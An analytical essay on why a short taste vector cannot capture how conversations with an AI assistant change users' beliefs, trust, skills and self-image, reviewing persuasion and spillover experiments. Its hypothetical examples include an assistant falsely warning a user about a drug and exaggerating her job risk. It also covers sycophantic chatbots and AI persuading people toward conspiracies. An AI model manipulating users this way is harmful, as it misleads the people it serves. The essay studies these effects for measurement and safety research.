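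The same reasoning works for a person with any number of opinions, n. If each opinion can change while the others stay the same, then for each one there must be a shift that has a dot product of zero with every other opinion's vector but not with its own. If an opinion's vector were a weighted sum of the others, any shift that left the others unchanged would leave that opinion unchanged too. So none of the n vectors is a weighted sum of the others, which requires the vectors to have at least n dimensions.

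Real beliefs may not be perfectly separate, and a model that allows small spillovers between them needs far fewer dimensions. A theorem that William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss published in 1984 implies that the number of dimensions then needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of opinions. For a million opinions with no spillover above 10%, about 5,500 dimensions are enough.

This saving does little for a vector as short as PReF's. A limit that the engineer Lloyd Welch derived for signals in 1974 can be adapted to n opinions and d dimensions:

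typical spillover ≥ √[(n − d) / (d × (n − 1))]

If a model represents 20 opinions with six numbers, the typical spillover from one opinion to another is at least 35%, however the modeller chooses the vectors and shifts. This figure is the root mean square over all pairs of opinions, so positive and negative spillovers do not cancel. For 100 opinions, the modeller needs at least 51 numbers to keep the typical spillover down to 10%.

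### Why surveys can't settle the question

According to *An attitude network analysis of post-national citizenship identities*, most research on political attitudes assumes that a hidden trait, such as conservatism, causes a person's survey answers. This is a factor model, and its traits form a short vector. In a network model, opinions influence one another directly, so the model doesn't need a hidden trait.

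A network model and a factor model can fit the same survey equally well. In 2018 the statistician Maarten Marsman and colleagues showed that the Ising model, the kind of network that Brandt and Sleegers adapted, has an equivalent factor model for yes-or-no answers. The factor model may need several traits, however.

For example, suppose a survey measures three opinions on a standard scale, and each pair has a correlation of 0.5. In a factor model, each opinion could be 0.71 times a shared trait plus a part of its own. In a network model, each opinion could settle at a third of the sum of the other two, plus a random part. With normally distributed answers, both models predict the same survey results, so adding respondents would not help choose between them. But they make different predictions about what happens when someone raises the first opinion by one point.

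| How the first opinion rises by 1 | Change in the second | Change in the third |
|---|---|---|
| Factor model: the argument changes only that opinion's own part | 0 | 0 |
| Factor model: the argument changes the shared trait | 1 | 1 |
| Network model: the argument raises the opinion and keeps it there | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If changing one opinion doesn't move the others, it is harder to represent a person with a short vector. Survey researchers usually treat the part of an opinion that is unrelated to the person's other opinions as noise and leave it out of their description of the person. But if an argument changes that part for months, it isn't noise, and a state that predicts the person's later opinions has to include it. Each opinion that can change in this way adds a number to the vector.

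Low static constraint, meaning a weak correlation between opinions across people, doesn't rule out spillover either. If an argument shifted two uncorrelated opinions by the same amount in everyone, they would still be uncorrelated. Finding out whether changing one opinion changes another therefore requires an experiment.

### Op-eds that changed one opinion at a time

Coppock and Green (2022), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, recruited participants from two online survey platforms, MTurk and Lucid, and from mailing lists of congressional staff, journalists, political professionals and people in finance, whom they call elites. Each participant read either nothing or one of four newspaper opinion pieces, which argued for cutting rail subsidies, introducing a flat tax, changing veterans' health care or deregulating banks. Everyone then answered four questions on each issue.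 All four pieces criticised government waste or interference, so a reader who applied one piece's criticism to the other issues would have changed their views on those too.

The articles changed opinions on their own subjects. Of 48 effects on questions about those subjects, 39 were statistically significant, and the average effect ranged from 0.22 standard deviations among the elites to 0.42 on MTurk. Of 144 effects on questions about the other issues, nine were significant. Chance alone would produce about seven, and none of the nine remained significant after Coppock and Green corrected for the number of tests. Their paper gives the average spillover as 1.4% of the direct effect, but *Errata*, a note that corrects nine errors in the paper, puts it at −1.7%. The 95% confidence interval runs from −8% to 6%.

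The researchers questioned participants again after 10 and 30 days, which gave them some time to work out what their new opinions implied. The targeted opinions were still different, but the others had not moved with them.

The survey correlations roughly indicate how much spillover to expect if the articles changed people's beliefs along the same lines on which they already differed. Careless or inconsistent answers lower all the correlations, but dividing the correlation across issues by the correlation within an issue mostly removes that effect.

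| Sample | People | Correlation within an issue | Correlation across issues | Implied spillover | Observed spillover (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTurk | 3,001 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 20% | 0.8% (−8.1% to 8.7%) |
| Elites | 2,181 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 56% | 6.4% (−25.7% to 26.2%) |
| Lucid | 2,524 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0% | −9.4% (−24% to 5%) |

The elites are the most informative group because their opinions were the most connected to begin with. Their interval is wide but excludes values near 56%. We learn little from the Lucid result because a factor model fitted to that sample would not have predicted any spillover.

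These results count against the usual rule for updating a taste vector, but not against using a vector of six numbers, because four issues that move separately need only four dimensions. In Dean and Morgenstern's rule, each item moves the taste vector along the item's own direction, so its effect on the user's taste for other items depends on how similar the items' vectors are. A modeller who derived those vectors from how elites' views correlate across issues would have predicted far too much movement on the other issues.

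An average near zero could hide real spillover in two ways. Coppock and Green acknowledge that the people who are easiest to persuade may also be those whose opinions are least connected. People may also connect their opinions in opposite ways, so that the effects cancel out. *The structure of mass political belief systems* (2025) describes an analysis by Baldassarri and Goldberg that sorted American voters into three groups. Economic and social attitudes followed the usual left-right pattern in the first group (33% of voters). In the second (40%), being on the right economically went with being on the left socially, or the reverse. The remaining 27% had only weak connections between the two. If a change in an economic opinion spilled over to social opinions by 30% in the first group, −30% in the second and 0% in the third, the average across all voters would be about −2%. The four articles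 all concerned economic policy, so this split may not explain their results, but an average over many people can't show that each person's opinions are separate.

Two further experiments tested more closely related opinions. In one, participants said whether employers should be allowed to refuse to hire gay people. Adding that the employers had deeply held religious convictions raised agreement by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale, and by 0.41 in a repeat. The added wording did not raise support for exempting officials who object to same-sex marriage, or for prayer in schools. This is a weak test because rewording a question may change the question people are answering rather than their opinions.

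The other used an experiment by Kris-Stella Trump and Ariel White, in which a graph with a stretched axis made the rise in American income inequality look steeper. The share of people who believed that inequality had risen went up by 26 percentage points, and by 23 when Coppock and Green repeated the experiment. People's belief that the economic system is fair fell by only 0.18 and 0.07 standard deviations, and neither change was significant. But both changes were in the expected direction. Their average, weighted by precision, is −0.10 and just short of significance, so the experiment doesn't rule out a small spillover.

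### Experiments designed to find spillover

A better test would predict in advance which opinions should move. Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt (2022) did this in two experiments with 3,004 and 2,999 Americans, reported in *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint*. They used a first survey to estimate a network of the sample's attitudes and registered predictions about which attitudes should change and by how much. They then tried to change some participants' attitudes to terrorism, crime or banking. Other attitudes also changed, and those closer to the targeted attitude in the network typically changed more.

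This is good evidence that spillover exists and follows a pattern. The pattern fits a network model, but it also fits a short vector, because closely correlated opinions would depend on the vector in similar ways and therefore move together. Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt found that changes in the other attitudes were generally related to changes in the targeted one. A shared trait could produce that result too, since people whose trait moved further would show larger changes in both. Their findings are also compatible with very small spillovers between distant issues, such as rail subsidies and veterans' health care.

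Keskintürk (2025), in *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies*, tested a possible reason why opinions so often fail to follow one another: looking for conflicts among one's beliefs takes effort. In the model, a person compares two related beliefs, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and brings the second into line with the first only if

λ × (gap between the beliefs)² > c × k

Here λ is how much the person dislikes inconsistency, k is the effort of searching for it, and c multiplies k, falling from 1 towards 0 as the connection between the beliefs becomes more obvious. Suppose λ is 1 and k is 0.2. The assistant has raised the receptionist's confidence that the rota is illegal to 0.9, while her confidence that the hospital also miscalculates holiday pay is 0.6. The squared gap is 0.09, which is less than 0.2, so she leaves the second belief alone. If a colleague remarks that the same manager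 handles both, and this lowers c to 0.4, the effort falls to 0.08, which is less than 0.09, so she revises the second belief.

*Evaluating Dynamic Constraint in Belief Systems*, a preprint, describes an experiment that divided 2,414 Americans among a control group and four treatment groups. Each treatment group received information about either income inequality or social mobility, which is how easily people move up or down the economic ladder. Two of these groups also read a sentence saying that some experts link the two subjects. The information changed beliefs about its own subject but had no detectable effect on beliefs about the other, even in the groups that read the linking sentence. The estimates for those groups were in the expected direction but very imprecise, so they don't rule out a modest effect. The preprint suggests that people may update their beliefs largely one subject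 at a time.

A more personal prompt had a larger effect. Coppock and Green found people who said they preferred a smaller government with fewer services but also wanted more spending on education. They told a random half of these people about the contradiction and asked about education again. Everyone then answered questions about five other kinds of spending, such as defence and foreign aid. Those who had heard about the contradiction wanted less spending on the other five, by 0.17 points on a scale from −1 to 1, and by 0.15 in a repeat with 609 people. Some of them may only have wanted to avoid looking inconsistent again. But the result suggests that pointing out a conflict in people's own answers can lead them to apply a principle from one subject to another, while a general remark about what experts think does not.

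### Conversations that reached beyond their subject

The best evidence for spillover comes from conversations. In an experiment by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, canvassers talked to voters on their doorsteps about transgender rights, and the conversations also changed the voters' opinions on gay rights. Coppock and Green cite this result as an exception to the narrow effects they describe.

An AI system produced a similar result with conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory with some of them for three rounds (about eight minutes) and discussed a neutral subject with the others. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief in the theory fell by 16.8 points more among those who had discussed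 the theory.

Participants in the first experiment also rated 15 widespread conspiracy theories before and after the conversation. The average rating fell by 3.05 points in the treatment group and rose by 1.64 in the control group. This difference of 4.7 points is 28% of the effect on the theory they had discussed. For theories that participants had believed at the start, the difference was 6.1 points, or 36%. Two months later it was still 5.3 points.

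The spillover figures above come from the original analysis, which used data later found to contain errors, so their exact sizes are less certain than they look. *Science*, which published the study, issued an expression of concern in 2026. Phelan explained in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the published data. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026, with 748 people in the first experiment instead of 774, and still report that the conversations reduced belief in unrelated conspiracies. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the paper's results in two independent experiments.

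Beliefs in different conspiracy theories are also more closely connected than opinions about rail subsidies and banks. The 15-theory questionnaire had a reliability of 0.90, which implies an average correlation of nearly 0.4 between the answers. It might therefore be worth including a number in a user's vector for general readiness to believe in conspiracies. But the theory under discussion lost several times as much support as the others, so representing the whole change would require another number for that theory.

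How the spillover came about is less clear. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one feature of these conversations at a time in two experiments with 2,193 people. The effect on the discussed theory persisted when the AI said it wanted to persuade, when it wrote half as much, and when it sent a single message instead of conversing. The effect shrank substantially only when the AI had to persuade without facts or arguments.

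If facts cause most of the change in belief, it isn't immediately clear why other theories also lose support, since evidence about the moon landings has no bearing on vaccines. Participants may have learned a general lesson, such as that impressive-looking evidence can have an ordinary explanation. Or the AI may have taught that lesson directly, since it also encouraged critical thinking in the 2024 experiments. In that case the conversation targeted all the theories to some extent, and the fall in the others isn't clear evidence that one belief moved another. For this reason, Coppock and Green require a treatment to bear on only one issue, a condition that an open-ended conversation rarely meets.

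Any general lesson may also fade faster than the change in belief. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025) reports that people became less likely to believe the claims they had discussed, but showed no lasting improvement in judging claims on their own.

Conversations can also affect attitudes and trust. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, people who had been unfavourable towards Jews became more favourable after an AI argued against an antisemitic conspiracy theory they believed. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), reports four experiments with 3,996 people in which AI models argued for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. The models could substantially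 raise or lower belief in the theory. People who heard arguments for it also reported more trust in AI than those who heard arguments against it.

The same experiments show why one number may not be enough to represent even a belief and the behaviour related to it. Participants wrote mock social media posts after the conversation. Arguing for the conspiracy and arguing against it both changed belief, but arguing against it greatly improved the posts while arguing for it had little effect on them. If a single number determined both belief and posts through fixed weights, raising and lowering belief by similar amounts should have changed the posts by similar amounts in opposite directions.

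### How far short experiments speak for months of conversation

Reading one article is a much weaker influence than talking to an assistant every day for months. In Keskintürk's model, this difference could affect whether a change in one belief spreads to others. In the earlier example, the receptionist ignored a gap of 0.3 between her two beliefs because its square, 0.09, was below the threshold of 0.2. If further conversations about the rota raised the gap to 0.5, its square would be 0.25, and she would revise her belief about holiday pay without any prompting. An experiment with a small effect on the targeted belief could therefore find no spillover, even though a stronger influence of the same kind would produce a lot.

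However, the strength and length of the influence can't be the whole explanation. The stretched graph had a very large effect on beliefs about inequality and changed little else, while an eight-minute conversation with GPT-4 Turbo affected beliefs in theories that most participants had not discussed. Coppock and Green also cite an experiment in which personal contact with immigrants reduced negative stereotypes but did not change views on immigration policy, even though contact is a richer experience than reading an article. How closely the beliefs are connected probably matters at least as much as how long the influence lasts.

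Political surveys may underestimate spillover in the receptionist's case. Someone can oppose rail subsidies and support spending on veterans without contradiction, but the receptionist would find it harder to believe both that the rota is illegal and that she was wrong to object to it. Coppock and Green expect more spillover between more tightly linked opinions. But a typical user also has many largely unrelated beliefs, about medicines, recipes, history and her relatives, and the experiments give no reason to expect that changing one of these would change the rest. If a short vector represented all of them, changing one would necessarily change some of the others.

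The assistant may also connect beliefs that its user would not have connected. Coppock and Green suggest that politicians hold consistent opinions because colleagues, interest groups and journalists keep criticising them for inconsistency, whereas ordinary voters rarely hear such criticism. An assistant that remembers past conversations could also point out inconsistencies, while one that avoids disagreement might leave them unmentioned for years. Two users with the same beliefs and the same new evidence could then end up with different opinions because their assistants behaved differently, so a state that leaves out the assistant's behaviour would not predict spillover well.

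It is hard to tell from records of ordinary use whether changing one belief moves the others. Over several months the assistant will probably discuss the rota, holiday pay and careers with the user, and it may lean the same way on all of them. The user's opinions would then move together even if none of them influenced another, and a model fitted to the record would describe the movement with one number. That model could predict well while the assistant kept the same leaning, but fail once it corrected the user on only one subject.

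A developer could separate these explanations with a longer version of the op-ed experiment. Over several months, the assistant would offer each consenting user accurate evidence about one randomly chosen subject, without raising a fixed list of related subjects. Users would rate their beliefs about all these subjects every month. For a random half of users, the assistant would also point out conflicts between their beliefs. Comparing the two halves would show how much of the spillover depends on the assistant pointing out these conflicts, and the monthly ratings would show whether untargeted beliefs follow the targeted one gradually or only once the gap between them is large.

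## What is lost when a conversation is stored as affinities for items

A researcher studying spillover has to record which beliefs a conversation changed, but a recommender model stores only how much the user likes each item afterward.

Suppose the receptionist has migraines, and her doctor has offered her a weekly injection that she would give herself at home. Her affinity for this treatment is 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. After she discusses it with the assistant, her affinity is 0.3. Any of these four conversations could have had that effect:

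- The assistant tells her, wrongly, that the drug damages the heart after several years.
- The assistant asks what matters most to her, and she decides that she would rather put up with migraines than organise her life around treating them.
- The assistant tells her that the doctors at her clinic recommend whatever drug companies pay them to recommend.
- The assistant convinces her that, with her changing shifts, she would keep missing injections.

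Three things could happen next. She could read convincing evidence that the drug is safe for the heart. She could see a new doctor who also recommends the injections and whom she has good reason to trust. Or she could agree to try the treatment for a month and give herself every injection on time. The table shows her affinity after each event, assuming for simplicity that each event completely reverses one kind of change and has no other effect.

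| What the conversation changed | After the correction | After the new doctor's advice | After a successful month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her belief about the drug's safety | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| What she cares about | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Her trust in her doctors | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Her confidence that she can keep to it | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

A model that stores only the 0.3 has to predict the same affinity after the correction in all four cases. If the four conversations are equally common, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is 0.4, which is wrong in all four. Data from more users wouldn't help, and neither would storing her earlier affinity, which was 0.7 in every case. The 0.3 may still predict whether she will book the injections tomorrow if nothing else happens, but it is not a sufficient state, because correcting her is one of the actions the assistant might take.

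A taste vector covers many items, and her affinities for the other items might reveal why she likes the injections less. The false warning should lower her liking for this drug alone, while her new priorities should lower it for every migraine treatment. If she has lost trust in her doctors, she should also be less keen on the blood test they suggested. If she doubts that she can keep to a routine, she should also be less keen on daily tablets. A model could use these patterns to infer the cause if it had data on her reactions to all these items since the conversation. If it has data only on her reaction to the injections, a fixed rule such as Dean and Morgenstern's will adjust her other affinities in the same way after all four conversations.

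### What the number leaves out

The most important loss is the reason for the receptionist's reluctance. Telling her that the drug is safe helps only if she thought it was dangerous, and an affinity doesn't show whether her beliefs or her wants changed. *When Information Affects Attitudes* describes two experiments in which a language model asked people about an attitude they held deeply and the belief most central to it. Some participants then read a factual argument against that belief, while others read an argument against a relevant belief they had not mentioned, or a placebo. Both kinds of argument weakened the beliefs they targeted, and the effects persisted a week later. But the argument against the central belief changed people's attitudes more, and for longer. To undo its false warning, the assistant therefore needs to know which belief makes the receptionist reluctant.

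Her reason also has a scope and sometimes conditions. She may distrust one doctor, everyone at the clinic or the whole profession, and the new doctor's advice will restore her affinity only if she doesn't distrust that doctor too. Or the assistant may have said that the drug is dangerous only in combination with another medicine she takes. If she stops taking that medicine in June, her affinity should return to 0.7 even though nobody has corrected anything. A model can't predict that change from a stored 0.3 alone.

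The number doesn't show how certain she is, either. She may have half-believed a passing remark, or she may have spent weeks reading about the supposed danger. Her affinity could be 0.3 in both cases, but a reassuring leaflet is more likely to change her mind if she only half-believed a remark.

If she remembers where a belief came from, she can reconsider it when she learns more about the source. Catching the assistant in a medical error may make her doubt its earlier warning too, but probably not if she remembers the warning only as something she read. How people see a source also affects how well it can correct them. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans each had a three-round discussion with ChatGPT about a misconception they held on economic policy. ChatGPT persuaded people less when they had been told that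 it was politically biased.

Finally, an affinity leaves out what she can do. Suppose that in a fifth conversation the assistant teaches her to inject herself safely. Her affinity may stay at 0.7, yet she can now start the treatment without a nurse. It may also stay the same if she instead comes to rely on the assistant to work out her injection dates and forgets how to do it herself.

### Five days of conversations with a personalised model

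These changes would matter less in practice if they moved together, because one could then stand in for the rest. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) measured many of them at once. In this Google DeepMind study, 992 people asked a language model for advice about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the model. One kept no information between sessions, one received summaries of the person's earlier conversations, and one received a profile based on a long questionnaire.

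People felt closer to the model as the days passed, by about 0.15 points a day on the questionnaire's scale. They also rated it as more competent and more useful, by 0.14 points a day each. But their ratings of how appropriate its responses were stayed flat, so a developer who had collected only the appropriateness ratings would have missed these changes.

The two personalised versions also had different effects. The table compares people who used each version, at the end of the study, with people whose model kept no information. The differences are adjusted for participants' earlier answers where Akbulut and colleagues had them.

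| Outcome, in the trial by Akbulut and colleagues | Model with summaries of past conversations | Model with a questionnaire profile |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the chatbot friendly, kind and pleasant | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Belief in one's own ability to cope | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Thinking it acceptable to ask chatbots for advice | −0.22 | −0.15 |
| Thinking it acceptable to seek care from chatbots | −0.18 | No clear difference |
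| Comfort with asking human experts for advice | No clear difference | +0.30 |

The groups liked the chatbot equally but ended up with different views about when to use one. All three became more accepting of asking chatbots for advice, so the negative numbers mean that this shift was smaller among people with a personalised model.

All three groups described their conversations as equally deep and intimate, but the number of personal details in the chat logs grew faster in the group whose model remembered earlier sessions. Over the five days, that group averaged 3.34 details and the group without personalisation averaged 3.04, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

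This is evidence that the outcomes can diverge, but some of the individual results are fragile. Akbulut and colleagues did not correct their exploratory tests, including those on disclosure counts and on the norms in the table, for multiple comparisons. Everyone in the study talked to a chatbot, and the topic changed every day, so the rise in closeness could come partly from the order of the topics or from answering the same questions repeatedly.

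### Certainty

A persuader can make people more or less sure of a view without changing which side they are on. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) therefore recorded stance and conviction separately in an experiment with 304 people. It distinguishes users who reverse their stance from users who keep it but become less certain. An affinity could fall by the same amount in both cases, so it may not show which one occurred.

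*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports a larger experiment with 1,968 people. GPT-4 discussed a political issue such as housing or immigration with them and tried to strengthen or weaken their view. A comparison group had a non-political conversation. GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in their views when it tried to, and the effect lasted for up to 21 days, but it showed no ability to increase their confidence. Sevi and Mekik, in *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*, describe what appears to be the same experiment and report an average loss of confidence of about 4 percentage points, based on the 1,293 people who took part both times.

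A model in which supporting and opposing arguments have equal and opposite effects would not predict this result. But people who are nearly certain at the start have little room to become more confident, which may explain part of the difference.

Repeated conversations don't necessarily produce a larger change. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italian adults discussed the same topic with the same language model once a week for four weeks. After each conversation, participants rated their conviction in their original arguments, how much their opinion had changed, and how human the model seemed. They also said how much of an imaginary €100 they would keep rather than give to a relevant charity. Convictions tended to persist from week to week.

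Carrillo and colleagues then tried to predict each answer from people's backgrounds, personalities and engagement. These factors explained 44% of the variation in how human the model seemed, 34% in reported opinion change, 26% in conviction and 24% in the money kept. The four answers may have partly different causes, although some may just be noisier than others. The study had no group without an AI, so we can't tell how much people would have changed anyway.

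### Skill

A user's work can improve while her skill at doing it alone declines. Liu, Christian and colleagues tested this in three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total (*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, 2026). In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and a randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with the answers. The researchers then removed it without warning, and everyone attempted three more problems alone.

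People with the AI solved more of the first 12 problems. On the last three, they solved 57% and skipped 20%, while the other group solved 74% and skipped 11%. But Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12. Weak students could meet that threshold more easily with an AI, so the AI group may have contained more of them.

A second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI appeared. Among the 585 people the researchers analysed, unaided performance was 71% for those who had used the AI and 77% for those who hadn't, a smaller gap than before but still significant. The difference in skipping rates, 10% against 7%, was no longer significant. So the evidence that help from an AI lowers unaided performance is better than the evidence that it makes people give up, and a single number for "dependence" would combine the two effects.

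How people used the AI also seemed to matter. Those who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%. Both groups had done about equally well on the initial test, but they chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them may explain the gap. The final problems came immediately after the practice, so the experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

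Even within one subject, some skills may suffer more than others. According to The Next Web's *Never-skilling*, programmers who had an assistant in Shen and Tamkin's experiment fell furthest behind in debugging, the skill they would need to fix the assistant's mistakes.

### Kinds of trust

Trust also has several parts. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, surveyed people in China and the United States and found four: emotional trust, trust in the AI's competence, trust in its goodwill and integrity, and a sense of risk. They identified these parts in answers from 1,546 people and confirmed them with another 1,426. They also found six typical combinations of the four. The surveys show how people differ, but not how each part changes when an assistant makes a mistake.

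An experiment with a robot gives some idea of what is lost. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people's ratings of the robot's warmth and competence both reached the 70s after it delivered materials successfully. When the robot later made a mistake the researchers had planned, the competence rating fell to the low 50s, but the warmth rating fell only to the mid-60s. After the robot used expressions to repair trust, the competence rating recovered only to the low 60s.

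The parts are not fully independent. *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025) cites evidence that people can come to trust a robot's judgement because it is attentive, as well as because it is competent. If this also holds for assistants, a warm manner could raise the receptionist's trust in the assistant's formulas without making them more accurate.

A developer also cannot infer trust from continued use. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed and observed 51 daily users of chatbots in the United States, Germany and Singapore. One woman's chatbot promised her a presentation for investors but, ten hours before the meeting, failed to deliver it. She kept using it because she felt it had made her more capable overall. A medical student who received a false figure in investment advice said he had never trusted the chatbot.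 A model that inferred trust from how often these people returned would be badly wrong about him. However, Beacock and colleagues recruited people who already used chatbots every day, so their study would not include anyone who had given up after such a failure.

### Self-image

Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) warn in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that long-term use of a chatbot can cause people to see themselves as more like it without realising. They cite the experiment by Li and colleagues, in which 92 Americans each had one conversation with GPT-4o, lasting nine minutes on average. Half discussed personal topics, such as what they would do if money were no object, and half discussed impersonal ones, such as why cats are popular online. Participants rated how well 20 traits described them, from 0% to 100%, before and after the conversation. Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o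 rate itself on the same traits 100 times and averaged its ratings for each trait.

The distance between a person and the chatbot was the sum of their differences on all 20 traits, with a maximum of 20. After personal conversations, the average distance fell from 4.19 to 3.83, or about 1.8 percentage points per trait. After impersonal conversations, it fell by less than half as much, and the change was not significant. Of the 46 people who had discussed personal topics, 33 said they had noticed no change in how they saw themselves.

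The shift is therefore small, and Li and colleagues describe it as short-term. They think it could accumulate but didn't test whether it lasted even a day, so the experiment doesn't establish the long-term effect that Denton and colleagues describe. The shift may also have another explanation. If GPT-4o rated itself favourably, anything that made people feel better about themselves would have moved them towards its ratings, and talking about their hopes for up to 15 minutes might do that whatever the chatbot's personality.

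People whose self-ratings moved further towards the chatbot's tended to enjoy the conversation more. A system that stored only their enjoyment would have recorded that the conversation went well, but not that their self-image had changed.

### Influence that affinities cannot show

Modellers often measure influence by comparing a user's affinities before and after an interaction. They might add up the squared differences, or compare the two taste vectors as Dean and Morgenstern do. Either way, the result is zero if the affinities stay the same, even if the user has changed in other ways.

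There may be many such changes. Suppose it takes 20 numbers to describe the receptionist's relevant beliefs, goals, skills and so on, and all her affinities depend only on six weighted sums of these numbers. Then there are at least 14 independent ways to change the 20 numbers, by any amount, without changing the sums or any of her affinities.

Two changes can also cancel out. Suppose her affinity for the injections is her confidence in the treatment (0.7) multiplied by her desire for fewer migraines (1). The assistant gives her the false warning, and her confidence falls to 0.5. In the same conversation, it exaggerates the risk that she will lose her job because of migraines, and her desire rises to 1.4. Her affinity is still 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7, so the measure is zero although she now has two false beliefs.

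A conversation can affect a user in ways that her stored affinities don't reflect until later. Suppose the assistant weakens her trust in doctors in March, when the system's list of items contains nothing medical, so her affinities stay the same. In June her doctor offers her injections and she refuses them. If the system has just added those injections to its list, it may record her reluctance as a preference she has always had, or attribute it to whatever she discussed in June.

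The measure can also make a safeguard look more effective than it is. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a flattering chatbot. Participants rated the chatbot's objectivity, trustworthiness and response quality, and said whether they would use it again. They also judged how far they were in the right in a conflict with someone else, and whether they should apologise or try to make amends. The labels changed participants' views of the chatbot but not its influence on them. A developer who looked only at how much people liked the chatbot could conclude that the labels had protected users.

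These gaps matter more once a developer uses the measure in training. If training rewards an assistant for keeping users coming back and penalises only changes in their affinities, it doesn't discourage answers that leave users less able to work alone. Following users for longer doesn't solve this by itself. Denton and colleagues note that recommender developers moved from counting clicks to tracking whether people kept using a service, but people may keep using a service because they are addicted to it.

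### Adding a few measured outcomes

A defender of short vectors can reply that a few extra measurements would fill the gaps that matter. In the migraine example, the developer would only need to ask the receptionist how safe she thinks the drug is, how far she trusts her doctors and how confident she is that she could keep to the schedule. If none of these three answers had changed, the only one of the four explanations left would be a change in what she cares about. The developer could predict every entry in the table from her affinity and her answers before and after the conversation.

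This is a good reply when the developer knows in advance which outcomes and interventions matter. The receptionist's affinities alone may be enough to choose her next film. The developer needs the three extra answers to decide whether to offer her a correction, another doctor or a trial month, but doesn't need a full account of her beliefs.

A developer can also compare versions of an assistant without modelling any one person in detail. To find out whether hints preserve skill better than full answers, the developer can test a random sample of users and compare the averages. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) proposes research of this kind, which would link consenting users' records to independent tests and randomly vary whether the AI gives answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation of their work.

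The developer has to choose measurements carefully because people may not notice how they have changed. Most participants in Li and colleagues' personal conversations noticed nothing, and the users in Akbulut and colleagues' trial reported similar levels of disclosure even where disclosure appeared to differ in the logs. Asking people whether an assistant has influenced them is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the same thing before and after. Denton and colleagues add that diaries and repeated surveys are hard to run at scale, and that a long-term change is hard to trace to one feature of an assistant when so much else happens in people's lives.

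A short list of outcomes works less well for predicting how someone will respond to an argument nobody anticipated. If the receptionist turned down the injections because her father is afraid of needles and she would have to keep them in his fridge, none of the three extra questions would reveal that reason. The assistant would need her own words to see that a lockable box might solve the problem. The list also would not show whether it was good for her to care less about her migraines.

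If a developer penalises changes in users' trust, skill and closeness when training an assistant, the training may favour forms of influence that affect none of the three. The developer could keep some outcomes out of training, use them only for checking, and replace them from time to time. Keeping the transcripts, with users' consent, would also let researchers look later for changes that nobody had thought to measure. They could not recover a user's skill from the transcripts, so the developer would have to test it at the time.
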